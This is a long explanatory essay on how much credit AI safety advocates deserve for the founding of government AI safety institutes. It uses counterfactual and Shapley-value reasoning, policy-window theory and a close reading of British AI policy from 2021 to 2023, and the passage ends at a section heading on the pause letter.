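# How much credit AI safety advocates deserve for government AI safety institutes

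## The institutes and the question of credit

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. That autumn, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something close to one.

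The institutes mainly run safety evaluations, which test what a model can do in a dangerous area, such as helping with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. They also do research, help to write technical standards, and serve as governments' point of contact with the AI companies and with each other. Otherwise, the institutes differ. Araujo and colleagues treat only the British, American and Japanese institutes as bodies of one type. The European Union's AI Office runs similar tests but also regulates the EU's whole AI market, Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre, and France's evaluation centre is part of a national policy that puts more weight on innovation. Funding also varied, from about £100 million for the British institute (the UK institute from here on) to $10 million for the American one (the US institute).

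In 2024 these governments formed an international network so that their institutes could share resources and run joint evaluations. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the UK institute as leading or co-leading many of the network's activities. The main dates are below, and most of them appear in Araujo and colleagues and in Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025, in *From Turing to Tomorrow*).

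| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Britain announces a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million |
| September 2023 | The taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day) |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; Britain and the United States announce their institutes |
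| February 2024 | Japan establishes its institute |
| May 2024 | Second summit, in Seoul |
| November 2024 | The international network meets in San Francisco |

Everything in the table after the first row happened within two years of ChatGPT's release. But some researchers, funders and organisations, referred to here as the AI safety community, had started working on catastrophic risk from advanced AI much earlier, before it was a mainstream concern. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. How much of what governments built in 2023 and 2024 would exist without the AI safety community?

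The word "before" in that definition matters a good deal. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk. Hinton's warnings would count as the community's work under a looser definition, but under this one they belong mostly to the reaction to the new systems. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate what share of a disease a risk factor causes. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that one could attribute 100 percent of breast cancer to being over fifteen. Broadening the definition of a cause raises its share without adding any knowledge. The heads of the leading AI companies are the hardest people to place, because several had long-standing ties to the community and also commercial reasons to talk to governments.

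### Two accounts of where the institutes came from

The shock-alone account, as it can be called, holds that ChatGPT would have led governments to create the institutes even without safety advocates. It had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, too many for any government to ignore. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* lists the first international initiatives on generative AI as the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of OECD reports and the British summit. These three quite different hosts acted at around the same time, as one would expect if the technology itself was the cause. Cheung's *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025) finds that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis.

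It is also not clear that governments needed anyone to give them the ideas. A House of Lords committee had proposed in 2018 that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. The EU had been designing an institution to govern AI since 2021. Boris Johnson, as prime minister, warned the UN General Assembly in 2019 of "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", an image that didn't require a policy researcher to suggest it. An expert body with no regulatory powers is also about the easiest thing for a worried government to create. Leicht (2024) observes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that new institutions meet much less resistance than new regulation does. If the institutes were that easy to create, a shock the size of ChatGPT could well have led governments to create them without advocates' help.

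A policy window is a short period in which an event makes governments ready to adopt ideas that others have already prepared. According to the policy-window account, ChatGPT drew attention to AI, and the safety community supplied the ideas and the people. Leicht, who works at an AI policy think tank, writes that organisations concerned with frontier AI saw such a window open in late 2022 and worked hard to use it.

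The best evidence for this account is what governments did just after the shock. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, a British white paper on AI regulation still put growth first and called it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on the new models. The taskforce that later became the UK institute began with a brief to secure "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". For years before that, British legislators had worried mainly about bias, transparency and social media, and the Lords committee that wanted a summit judged the real risks of AI to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The institute Britain set up examines models for their usefulness to people making biological weapons. Someone had to put that concern on the agenda, since alarm about a chatbot could also have led to an office for disinformation, copyright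 or lost jobs. Cheung's finding leaves room for this too, because she traces the British change to a frame of threat as well as to the sense of crisis, and people had to create that frame.

Both accounts grant that ChatGPT mattered enormously. They disagree about what governments would have done after its release in November 2022 if no safety community had existed. The creation of similar bodies in seven jurisdictions is weak evidence that demand was general, because several of them followed Britain's example. Araujo and colleagues describe the American and Japanese institutes, like the British one, as heavily influenced by the British process that led to Bletchley, and Singapore remodelled an existing body on the same pattern. If Britain's choice depended on a handful of advocates, then several other governments' choices indirectly did too.

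### Counterfactual credit and its five margins

Counterfactual credit is the difference an actor made, measured against what would probably have happened without that actor. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a subtraction:

Counterfactual impact (agent) = value (world) − value (world without the agent)

The subtraction requires specifying what "the world without the agent" means, because a causal claim is vague until somebody names the intervention. Levine raises this issue about obesity and mortality, drawing on the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. The number of deaths that eliminating obesity would prevent depends on how it is eliminated, because changed diets, liposuction and gene therapy would have different effects on mortality.

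Removing the AI safety community can likewise mean several things. One could remove only the open letters of 2023, or the preceding decade of grants, fellowships and research. One could also imagine that nobody had ever worried about superintelligent machines. In that case OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a non-profit to build artificial general intelligence for the benefit of humanity, might not have existed, and neither might ChatGPT. This last version doesn't help in judging credit, because it removes the shock of ChatGPT's release along with the advocacy. The workable version keeps the technology and its timing as they were and removes the community's policy research, its lobbying and the people it sent into government.

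Advocates may also deserve different amounts of credit for five aspects of an institute: whether it exists, when it began, what it works on, who staffs it and whether it lasts. Suppose Britain would have founded some AI body in 2023 regardless. Advocates would then deserve no credit for its existence, but might still deserve a great deal for its focus if it would otherwise have spent its £100 million on getting British firms to adopt chatbots. Staffing is a separate question because few people in early 2023 knew how to test a language model for dangerous capabilities, and an institute without them could have had the same name and mandate and done little.

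In an essay, Leicht praises the institutes as the main success of the period but argues that safety advocates endangered them by tying them to more contentious policy. The US institute depended on a presidential executive order that the next president was likely to attack. If Leicht is right, the same people could deserve credit for an institute's existence and some blame for its fragility.

### Why the shares can add up to more than the whole

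When two causes are both needed, each can seem to deserve nearly all the credit. In Sempere's simplest example, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. The project would fail without Alice, so her counterfactual impact is 15 units. Bob's is also 15, for the same reason, so their impacts add up to 30 units, twice what the project produced.

Measuring credit by counterfactual impact can also fail in the opposite way, by giving no one credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and each would have done so without the other. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of zero.

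This also happens outside thought experiments. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* discusses a study that attributed 39.1 percent of worldwide deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8 percent to alcohol, 19.0 percent to a diet low in fruit, 18.6 percent to high body mass and 7.3 percent to chewing tobacco. These shares add up to 115.8 percent, before counting any other cause. The total can correctly exceed 100 percent because a death that required both smoking and drinking counts toward both shares.

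An example shows how this works for the institutes. It uses made-up numbers for the chance that a government has founded an AI safety institute by the end of 2023.

| | With the ChatGPT shock | Without the shock |
|---|---|---|
| With advocacy | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Without advocacy | 0.20 | 0.01 |

If the shock occurs, advocacy raises the chance from 0.20 to 0.90, a difference of 0.70. If advocacy is present, the shock raises the chance from 0.02 to 0.90, a difference of 0.88. The two differences sum to 1.58, but having both causes instead of neither raises the chance by only 0.89. A supporter of the safety community can therefore correctly attribute 0.70 of that 0.89 to advocacy, while a sceptic using the same table can correctly attribute 0.88 of it to ChatGPT.

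Sempere's preferred remedy is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It is the average amount a cause adds across every possible order of adding the causes one at a time. With two causes there are two orders. Advocacy adds 0.01 if it comes first (from 0.01 to 0.02) and 0.70 if it comes second, for an average of 0.355. The shock adds 0.19 if it comes first and 0.88 if it comes second, for an average of 0.535. The shares now sum to 0.89, as they should. Sempere lists always summing to the total as one of the properties that single out the Shapley value. The others are that equal contributors get equal shares, the order of arrival does not matter, and someone who never changes anything gets nothing.

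Alone, advocacy adds 0.01 and the shock adds 0.19. The remaining 0.69 of the gain appears only when both are present, and the method gives half of it, 0.345, to each, which brings advocacy's share to 0.355. Nothing in the history of 2023 makes an even split the true one. Levine, following the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, goes further and holds that attempts to divide up causation among forces that act together are meaningless. That seems too strong if the aim is a fair convention for sharing praise, but about right if the aim is to find out what happened.

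A second reason for caution is that Shapley shares, used carelessly, can lead to worse decisions. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 and cannot get it back. Alice can complete the joint project and add 15 units, or fund something else worth 10. Her Shapley share of the joint project is only 7.5, so if she compared that share with the 10, she would choose the alternative and leave the world 5 units worse off. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people deciding what to do should ask what difference their act makes, not what their share of the total is. By December 2022 ChatGPT was like Bob's money, because OpenAI had released it and no decision by advocates or officials could take it back. For the question of how much would have happened without the safety community once ChatGPT was out, the relevant number in the example is therefore 0.70.

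A funder deciding in 2016 whether to pay for AI policy research, by contrast, could not count on a shock. If it put even odds on one arriving in time, the expected gain from its advocacy was half of 0.70 plus half of 0.01, or 0.355. This equals the Shapley value because, with two causes, averaging over the order is the same as giving the other cause an even chance of already being present. The two figures therefore suit different questions, and someone arguing about past institutes can easily switch from one to the other.

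The dispute depends mainly on the 0.20 in the table, the chance of an institute with the shock but without the advocates. Someone who believes the shock alone was enough might put that chance at 0.80, which would reduce advocacy's difference from 0.70 to 0.10 and its Shapley value to 0.055. This estimate matters more than twice as much as any choice of formula, and nobody can observe the true value.

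The table also counts only whether an institute existed by a fixed date. Suppose a government would certainly have founded its institute, and advocacy only brought the founding forward by 18 months, from May 2025 to November 2023. Anyone who checked at the end of 2023 would give advocates full credit, because the institute would not have existed without them, but anyone who checked at the end of 2025 would give them none for its existence. Advocates would have contributed 18 extra months of work, which is half of the institute's operating time by November 2026 and 15 percent by November 2033.

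Eighteen months could still matter a lot. Models released in that time got tests they would otherwise have missed, and the early institute had the chance to set practices that others copied. A delayed institute might also never have opened. Britain changed its government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, so an institute due to open in May 2025 would have needed the new government's support.

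### Windows and the people who wait for them

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government and published the theory in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately. In the problem stream, issues compete for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government develop ideas and solutions, often with no particular problem in mind. The political stream consists of the national mood, elections and other conditions that give politicians a motive to act. Occasionally a window opens in which someone can join the streams. Kingdon called the people who invest their time and money in joining them policy entrepreneurs.

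In this theory, a solution usually has to exist before a government takes an interest in the problem. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains that attention jumps quickly from issue to issue, while a workable proposal takes years or decades to develop and to become familiar to the people who must accept it. By the time ministers care about a problem, it is too late to start drafting, so they either take a proposal that already exists or turn to another issue. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows of opportunity open, but most close before anyone can use them.

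This is the main theoretical reason for putting a low number in the contested cell. If attention usually comes to nothing when no solution is ready, then ChatGPT without a prepared safety community might have led to some speeches, a consultation and not much else. The counterargument is that ChatGPT was unusual because attention to a scandal or an accident fades, whereas AI companies kept renewing attention by releasing stronger models. When attention lasts for years, there is time to write a proposal from scratch, so without advocates an institute would more likely have come later than not at all. Leicht makes a related concession from the advocates' side, that moderately harmful AI incidents on the way to more dangerous systems would presumably have raised awareness anyway.

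Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for the big wave, which suggests, as Cairney says, that the environment explains more than any individual's skill. Cairney adds that later studies of smaller countries and local government found that entrepreneurs had more influence there. Britain is not a small country, but its decisions about AI in 2023 went through a prime minister and a few advisers, so a small number of well-placed people could plausibly have counted for more there than in Washington.

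DeLeo and colleagues report complaints that scholars apply the theory loosely and define its terms differently. This is a problem here because almost any new policy can be described afterwards as the result of someone using a policy window. The theory is only useful for explaining the institutes if it makes claims that could prove false. It implies that recognisable proposals for government testing of frontier models were circulating before officials wanted them, that identifiable people brought those proposals into government, and that governments which felt the shock without such people nearby did something different.

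A second body of theory concerns experts in particular. An epistemic community, in the political scientist Peter Haas's definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members also share beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a common policy project. The nuclear scientists and strategists behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 are a standard example. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to AI researchers and campaigners in general, a much wider group than the safety community. He took from the scholar Mai'a Cross five conditions under which such a network tends to get its way:

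- The issue is uncertain and politically salient.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The field has respected quantitative data, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts get in early, or at a technocratic stage, before the terms of debate harden.
- They are credible, and more united than their rivals.

Belfield thought in 2020 that most of these held for AI but that the window of influence might be shrinking as the subject lost its novelty. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the subject new again, so in 2023 salience came almost entirely from outside the safety community. Access and unity had to exist beforehand, because a network of trusted advisers can't be built in a few weeks. Even on this theory, then, the shock and the prior work are complements, so their shares of credit add up to more than the whole.

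The condition about data fitted worst. In early 2023, little data existed on whether AI models could help cause a catastrophe, and advocates relied heavily on argument and on the standing of those who agreed with them. The lack of data may help explain why the community's success came in the form of testing bodies. A government that is worried but lacks data can agree to collect some without committing itself to much else.

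In his survey, Belfield also records that the AI community had proposed and lobbied for Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government established in 2018. So expert pressure could produce a new public body without a shock. But that body worked on the responsible use of data and AI, which was what British politicians cared about then, and did not test models for catastrophic risk.

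### Evidence about a single case

Nobody can rerun 2023 to test what led to the institutes. To explain a single event, social scientists often use process tracing. They follow the chain of decisions step by step and ask how surprising each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true, and how surprising if it were false. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave these tests of evidence their usual names in the 1990s.

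A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to remain viable. If safety researchers supplied the design of an institute, their proposals must predate the government's decision. Finding an early proposal proves little, since officials never read many of the proposals people write, but finding that none existed would nearly rule out the hypothesis. An internal government draft that reproduced passages from an advocate's memo would pass a smoking-gun test, because it would come close to proving that the memo mattered. The lack of such a draft would mean little, since influence seldom leaves such clear evidence. Most evidence is what Van Evera called a straw in the wind, which favors one conclusion but is weaker than the evidence from either of these tests.

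Probabilities make the asymmetry plain, though the numbers are again only illustrative. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that advocates supplied the design, and that an early proposal would turn up 95 percent of the time if they did and 60 percent of the time if they did not. Finding one raises the probability to about 61 percent, while establishing that there was none lowers it to 11. Suppose also that a copied passage would turn up 30 percent of the time if advocates supplied the design and 2 percent of the time otherwise. From the same starting point, finding one raises the probability to about 94 percent, while searching and finding none lowers it only to 42.

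Process tracing can show that an idea travelled from a particular report into a particular ministry, but it cannot by itself show that no other report would have had the same effect. Similarly, a historian could trace calculus to Newton's papers without showing that mathematics needed Newton. Assessing counterfactual credit also requires asking who else was available, what they were proposing, and what comparable governments did without the same advocates.

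The most common evidence is what participants say about their own role, and it is usually weak. People remember the meetings they attended and know little about the others. Advocates who raise money on their record have a reason to describe it generously, though some also have a reason to keep quiet where a link to effective altruism has become a political liability. Officials like to present their conclusions as their own. Some writers acknowledge the problem. For example, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, asks readers to "discount accordingly".

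Opponents of the AI safety community are no more reliable as witnesses to its influence than its supporters are. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed Open Philanthropy had funded a global campaign of alarm. His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39 percent in the United States, but the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. Sacks also wanted industry-friendly AI policy, so he had as much to gain from making the community look powerful as its fundraisers did. Because both sides had a reason to exaggerate the community's influence, their agreement about it is weaker evidence than it seems.

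Honest sources can misremember details that matter. On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* reports, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, that Sunak asked why they had signed a declaration comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, did not publish the statement that fits this description until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard of it in advance, since the signatures must have taken time to collect, or the two sources may have confused separate conversations. This matters because, if TIME's version is right, an advocacy group's statement was shaping the prime minister's questions before the public had seen it.

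The government's account of the meeting, which the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI* reproduces, supports a more modest claim, that the talk covered risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". This shows that the subject had reached Downing Street by late May, but not who had brought it there.

Much of the published analysis also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Belfield was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both centres are part of the community whose influence is in question. The dates and documents in these accounts are still usable because others can check them, but the writers' judgements about causes deserve more suspicion, except where a writer concedes a point that hurts his own side, as Leicht does about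 awareness.

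## British AI policy in the first months after ChatGPT

If the policy-window account is right, a government that was shocked by ChatGPT while safety advocates had little influence on its policy should have done something other than found an AI safety institute. Britain between 30 November 2022 and late April 2023 is the closest case. Ministers had seen what the new systems could do and wanted to respond, but most of the public campaign about catastrophic risk had not yet happened. In those five months the government published a plan for AI regulation that left the new models alone, and it announced £100 million to develop British AI capability.

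The £100 million is fairly good evidence that the shock of ChatGPT alone led to an industrial programme, and the regulatory plan is much weaker evidence. Advocates had some presence in both cases, so neither is a clean test.

### Policy before the shock

From 2016, British AI policy was based on the view that regulators should focus on present problems, such as biased or opaque decisions, and that existing regulators could deal with them. Ritchie and colleagues trace this view through a series of reports. In October 2016, a House of Commons committee wanted further study before any regulation. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, advised against overarching rules for machine learning in April 2017, and in 2018 the government agreed with the House of Lords that blanket rules for AI would be inappropriate. After Brexit, ministers began to advertise this light-touch approach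 as an advantage over the EU.

In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, the UK government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* set out a scheme for regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The minister's foreword promised a white paper, a formal statement of policy, later that year.

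Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote the fullest history of this period from inside the safety community. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was sending the government advice in 2022 and 2023, and a story in which ministers neglected catastrophic risk until events forced them to address it would suit GovAI. But the government's own documents support the general outline. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, a journal article from outside GovAI, also supports it, describing the same reliance on existing regulators but assessing the results more favourably.

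### The 2021 passage on long-term risk

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, is an exception to this pattern. It is mostly about investment, skills and adoption, but in a section near the end the government promises to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with broad human-level abilities whose goals conflict with what people want. The government also commits the Office for AI, a small government unit, to coordinating work across departments to assess long-term AI safety, including whether the government has enough technical expertise. It commits officials to working with national security, defence and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

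So the concern that later defined the UK institute was in a government strategy 14 months before ChatGPT, as the policy-window account requires.

It is harder to find out who pressed for the paragraph about non-aligned AGI. In the strategy, the government credits the AI Council, an independent committee of experts, with a "key role" in the document as a whole. *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024) adds that the council had published a roadmap with 16 recommendations that January and had led the consultation with the wider AI community. The University of Birmingham traced the strategy to that roadmap and to a 2017 report on growing the AI industry. These accounts don't explain why the strategy includes the paragraph about non-aligned AGI.

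Some people in effective altruism credit the passage to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that advises governments on extreme risks, and in particular to its report *Future Proof*. They may be right, but they offer no draft, memo or official's account as evidence. Ritchie and colleagues, who would have had reason to trace the passage to their own circle, mention it without naming anyone behind it. CLTR was also tiny at the time. *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team* (2021) dates from December, three months after the strategy. A handful of people can still get a paragraph into a government document, especially if one official already agrees with them. The term "non-aligned" comes from the safety community, so whoever drafted the passage had probably read or talked to someone in it, but nothing more is known about how the term reached the strategy.

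The passage also seems to have had little effect at first. The July 2022 paper, published ten months later, prioritised known risks over hypothetical ones.

### Safety organisations in Westminster and Whitehall

Four British organisations matter here. The older two were academic: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. GovAI began inside FHI in 2018 and became independent in 2021. Only CLTR was set up chiefly to advise government.

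Their researchers had been talking to Parliament for years. *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, by the APPG for Future Generations, describes a July 2017 meeting on how to make AI safe, where Bostrom and CSER's Shahar Avin spoke. (An APPG, or all-party parliamentary group, is an informal group of members of both houses with no official powers.) That September, Miles Brundage of FHI was one of eight experts at a similar meeting, according to APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017). Its chair was Lord Clement-Jones, who also chaired the Lords committee on AI.

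The committee heard from both academic centres as well. CSER's submission, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017), opened with the benefits of AI and how to distribute them. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that FHI's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety, although Bostrom didn't go into the risks when he appeared as a witness. The committee concluded that the real risks were mundane. When the Lords debated its report in November 2018, Lord Browne praised Avin's views and mentioned meeting experts at CSER the week before, but his subject was autonomous weapons (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018).

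Safety researchers therefore had access to legislators at least five years before ChatGPT, but for most of that time legislators listened to them without making much policy. This is evidence that the community's arguments weren't enough on their own to change policy. It also shows that the people and relationships were in place before anyone in government urgently needed them.

The most specific proposals came in 2022, when the government commissioned an independent review of how much computing power, or compute, the country would need. Heim and Anderljung (2022) responded for GovAI in August with *Future of Compute Review*, which stressed the risks from advanced AI systems that large amounts of compute make possible. GovAI recommended controlled access to models, so that outsiders could use and study them with less danger of misuse. A second submission, *Future of compute review* by Whittlestone,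 Avin and colleagues (2022), came from people at CLTR, CSER, another Cambridge laboratory and the AI company Anthropic. They framed their evidence around the goals of the 2021 National AI Strategy, so advocates could by now use that document to hold the government to its stated goals.

These organisations were less independent of one another than the list suggests. Jess Whittlestone, the second submission's lead author, had moved from CSER to CLTR and was also affiliated with GovAI, according to GovAI's profile page.

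The review panel published its report on 6 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT. The panel's chair was Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president at Google, according to techUK's *Future of Compute Review report published*. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, the advocates Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) complained that the panel had given the risks of compute-intensive AI "only a short paragraph in a long report" and no practical recommendations. They wanted the government to explore requiring companies to report very large training runs and requiring compute providers to check who their biggest customers were. They also suggested attaching safety conditions to large allocations of public computing power.

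This episode fits poorly with a simple version of the policy-window account. The advocates had a worked-out proposal, an official review had invited evidence on the subject, and ChatGPT had made AI the biggest technology story in the world, yet the review panel left the proposal out. The panel had started work the previous summer and been asked about supply, not safety, which may explain the omission, but both points would apply to much government business in early 2023.

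### The March 2023 white paper

The white paper came out on 29 March. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), existing regulators were to apply five general principles, such as fairness and accountability, at first without any new legal duty to do so. A central team in government would monitor risks across the economy. There would be no new AI regulator, and the government judged action aimed specifically at foundation models premature. (Foundation models are large models, like the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks.)

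The government mentions existential risk in only part of one sentence, in a box about the central team. It gives existential risks from artificial general intelligence and AI biosecurity risks as examples of "high impact but low probability" risks that the team would monitor. In the next sentence, it explains that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk.

Most of this document is weak evidence of how ChatGPT affected policy, because its main design was settled before ChatGPT existed. The government had first promised it for early 2022 and then for later that year, and the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, treats it as a further development of the July 2022 approach. The lack of a safety institute in it is therefore little evidence of what ministers would have done in response to ChatGPT.

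The pages on foundation models are more informative. In them, officials cited 2023 articles about ChatGPT and mentioned a taskforce that the government had announced only that month, so they must have been writing after ChatGPT's release and quite close to publication. They had considered large language models specifically and chose to wait.

The same pages also cite advocates. The government suggested that one way to keep track of large language models was to monitor the compute used to train them, possibly through "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". That paragraph ends by citing the 2022 submission from CLTR and its partners, and the government went on to ask the public whether measuring compute could help to govern foundation models. Elsewhere the government cited a 2021 paper by Whittlestone and Jack Clark of Anthropic on why governments should monitor AI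 development, and safety work by Anthropic and by Conjecture, a London AI safety company.

The footnote on compute is the closest thing to conclusive evidence of safety advocates' influence in these months. It shows that a safety organisation's proposal reached a government policy paper within a year. But the paper mentioned the proposal only as a possibility in a case study, just after saying that specific action would be premature. Although ChatGPT was in the news and officials had the community's work, safety advocates had obtained only a consultation question.

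### The taskforce as first announced

The Foundation Model Taskforce is a better test because the government conceived it after ChatGPT, and no long drafting history tied ministers to a particular purpose.

The earliest known push for something like it came from the AI Council. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (AI Council, 2023) recounts that the council sent ministers a memo in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, urging rapid action to build national capability in large language models. The five members who led the follow-up work included computer scientists and the head of Faculty, an AI company, and none worked at FHI, CSER, GovAI or CLTR. The general mood favoured them. In February 2023 Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, jointly called for Britain to organise itself around science and technology in *A New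 National Purpose*.

On 13 March the UK government announced the taskforce in an update of its foreign and security policy. The government cited ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, as the reason, and said it aimed to advance Britain's "sovereign capability" in foundation models so that the country would be at the forefront of the technology. The passage on the taskforce doesn't mention safety.

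The UK government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April. According to its *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would invest in infrastructure for foundation models and in procurement for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and it would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. They made an economic case for it, citing research suggesting that broad adoption of foundation models could triple national productivity growth, and they mentioned faster diagnosis and help for teachers. The government separately announced about £900 million more for a supercomputer and other computing resources.

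By now safety was prominent in ministers' language. They wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety and reliability "exactly what this taskforce will prioritise". Someone who read only those phrases could conclude that the safety institute already existed in outline.

But Donelan also said that safety would give the public and businesses the trust they needed to adopt the technology. This is the kind of safety a car maker wants, a quality that helps to sell the product. The announcement contains nothing about biological weapons, loss of control or extinction, and no plan to examine other companies' models before release. The two outsiders the government quoted in support were the chair of the Alan Turing Institute (the national centre for AI research) and Marc Warner of Faculty, one of the five AI Council members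 behind the follow-up work.

By April 2023 the council, a body outside the safety organisations, had proposed government testing of AI models to ministers. Its briefing that month listed seven things that a national capability in foundation models should do, the first of which was to provide a "proving ground" for rigorous testing of what the models could and could not do. The cover note specifies testing before deployment. In a passage on national security, the council also asked for places to test the capabilities of models already on the market.

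This is the strongest evidence from the period for the shock-alone account. Advocates cannot claim that nobody else would have thought of testing. But the harms on the council's list were bias, false information, privacy, monopoly, job losses and the marginalisation of vulnerable groups. A testing body built from this briefing would probably have spent most of its time on those, with some work on security. It might have been useful, but it would have been quite different from an institute that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

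### How much the first months can show

The white paper came only four months after ChatGPT's release, and the taskforce only five. Governments often respond to a new technology by funding industry first and turning to the risks later, because the benefits have organised supporters from the start. Pressure for stronger measures was also building outside the safety community. Clement-Jones, whose committee had played down superintelligence in 2018, dismissed the white paper's approach as "toothless exhortation" and attacked the failure to regulate AI development. If the taskforce would have turned to catastrophic risk by the end of 2023 anyway, its purpose in April is weak evidence of what advocates added.

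OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, on 14 March, the day after the government announced the taskforce. Ministers had therefore chosen the taskforce's original aim without having seen GPT-4. By the 24 April announcement, GPT-4 had been out for nearly six weeks, and an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful systems had drawn wide attention. The announcement kept the industrial aim, but it used the language of safety throughout, while the March passage had not used it at all. Either GPT-4 or the letter could explain the change, and the dates don't show which.

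A reader might start out undecided about whether Britain, without the advocates, would have kept its industrial programme through 2023 or turned to catastrophic risk anyway. As a rough estimate, an industrial taskforce in April might be 90 percent likely in the first case and 60 percent likely in the second, since the turn could easily have come later. If so, the evidence raises the probability of the first case from 50 to 60 percent. A reader who thinks governments react quickly would lower the 60 percent estimate for the second case and become more confident in the first, but that estimate would have to fall to 10 percent for the probability of the first case to reach 90 percent.

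These months do not show how ChatGPT would have affected British policy without a safety community, because that community had already helped shape some of the wording officials used. Without it, the white paper might not have mentioned existential risk or compute reporting. Yet years of evidence sessions and submissions, even combined with the release of ChatGPT, had produced only an industrial taskforce. The value of that earlier work depended on someone using it after April, when the taskforce's purpose changed.

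By 24 April 2023 Britain had a new AI organisation with £100 million and direct access to the prime minister. The documented push for it came mainly from people who wanted national capability, so safety advocates can claim little credit for the money. They may deserve credit for how it was later used, but the evidence on the organisation's eventual focus is less firm. Redirecting a funded body that already has the prime minister's attention is far easier than persuading a government to create one, which may be why such a small community could attempt it.

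## How the British taskforce became a safety institute

Ministers changed the Foundation Model Taskforce's purpose before it had a research team. On 24 April 2023 the government described it as a programme to build national AI capability and improve public services. By 18 June ministers had made safety research its main task for the coming months, and on 2 November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

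| Date in 2023 | What the government wanted from the taskforce |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Sovereign capability in foundation models, pilots in public services, safe adoption |
| 24 May | Better public services, with the AI companies' help, and also "approaches to AI safety" |
| 12 June | "Cutting-edge safety research" |
| 18 June | Safety research as a key focus before a global summit, alongside British capability |
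| 7 September | A research team to evaluate risks from the most advanced models |
| 2 November | A permanent institute for testing and safety research, with the work on capability and public services left to the department |

The New Statesman (2023) reported the shift toward safety in June, so ministers made that decision in about eight weeks, between late April and mid-June. Researchers who arrived in the autumn may deserve credit for what the institute became, but they can't have caused the shift.

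### The pause letter and Hogarth's essay

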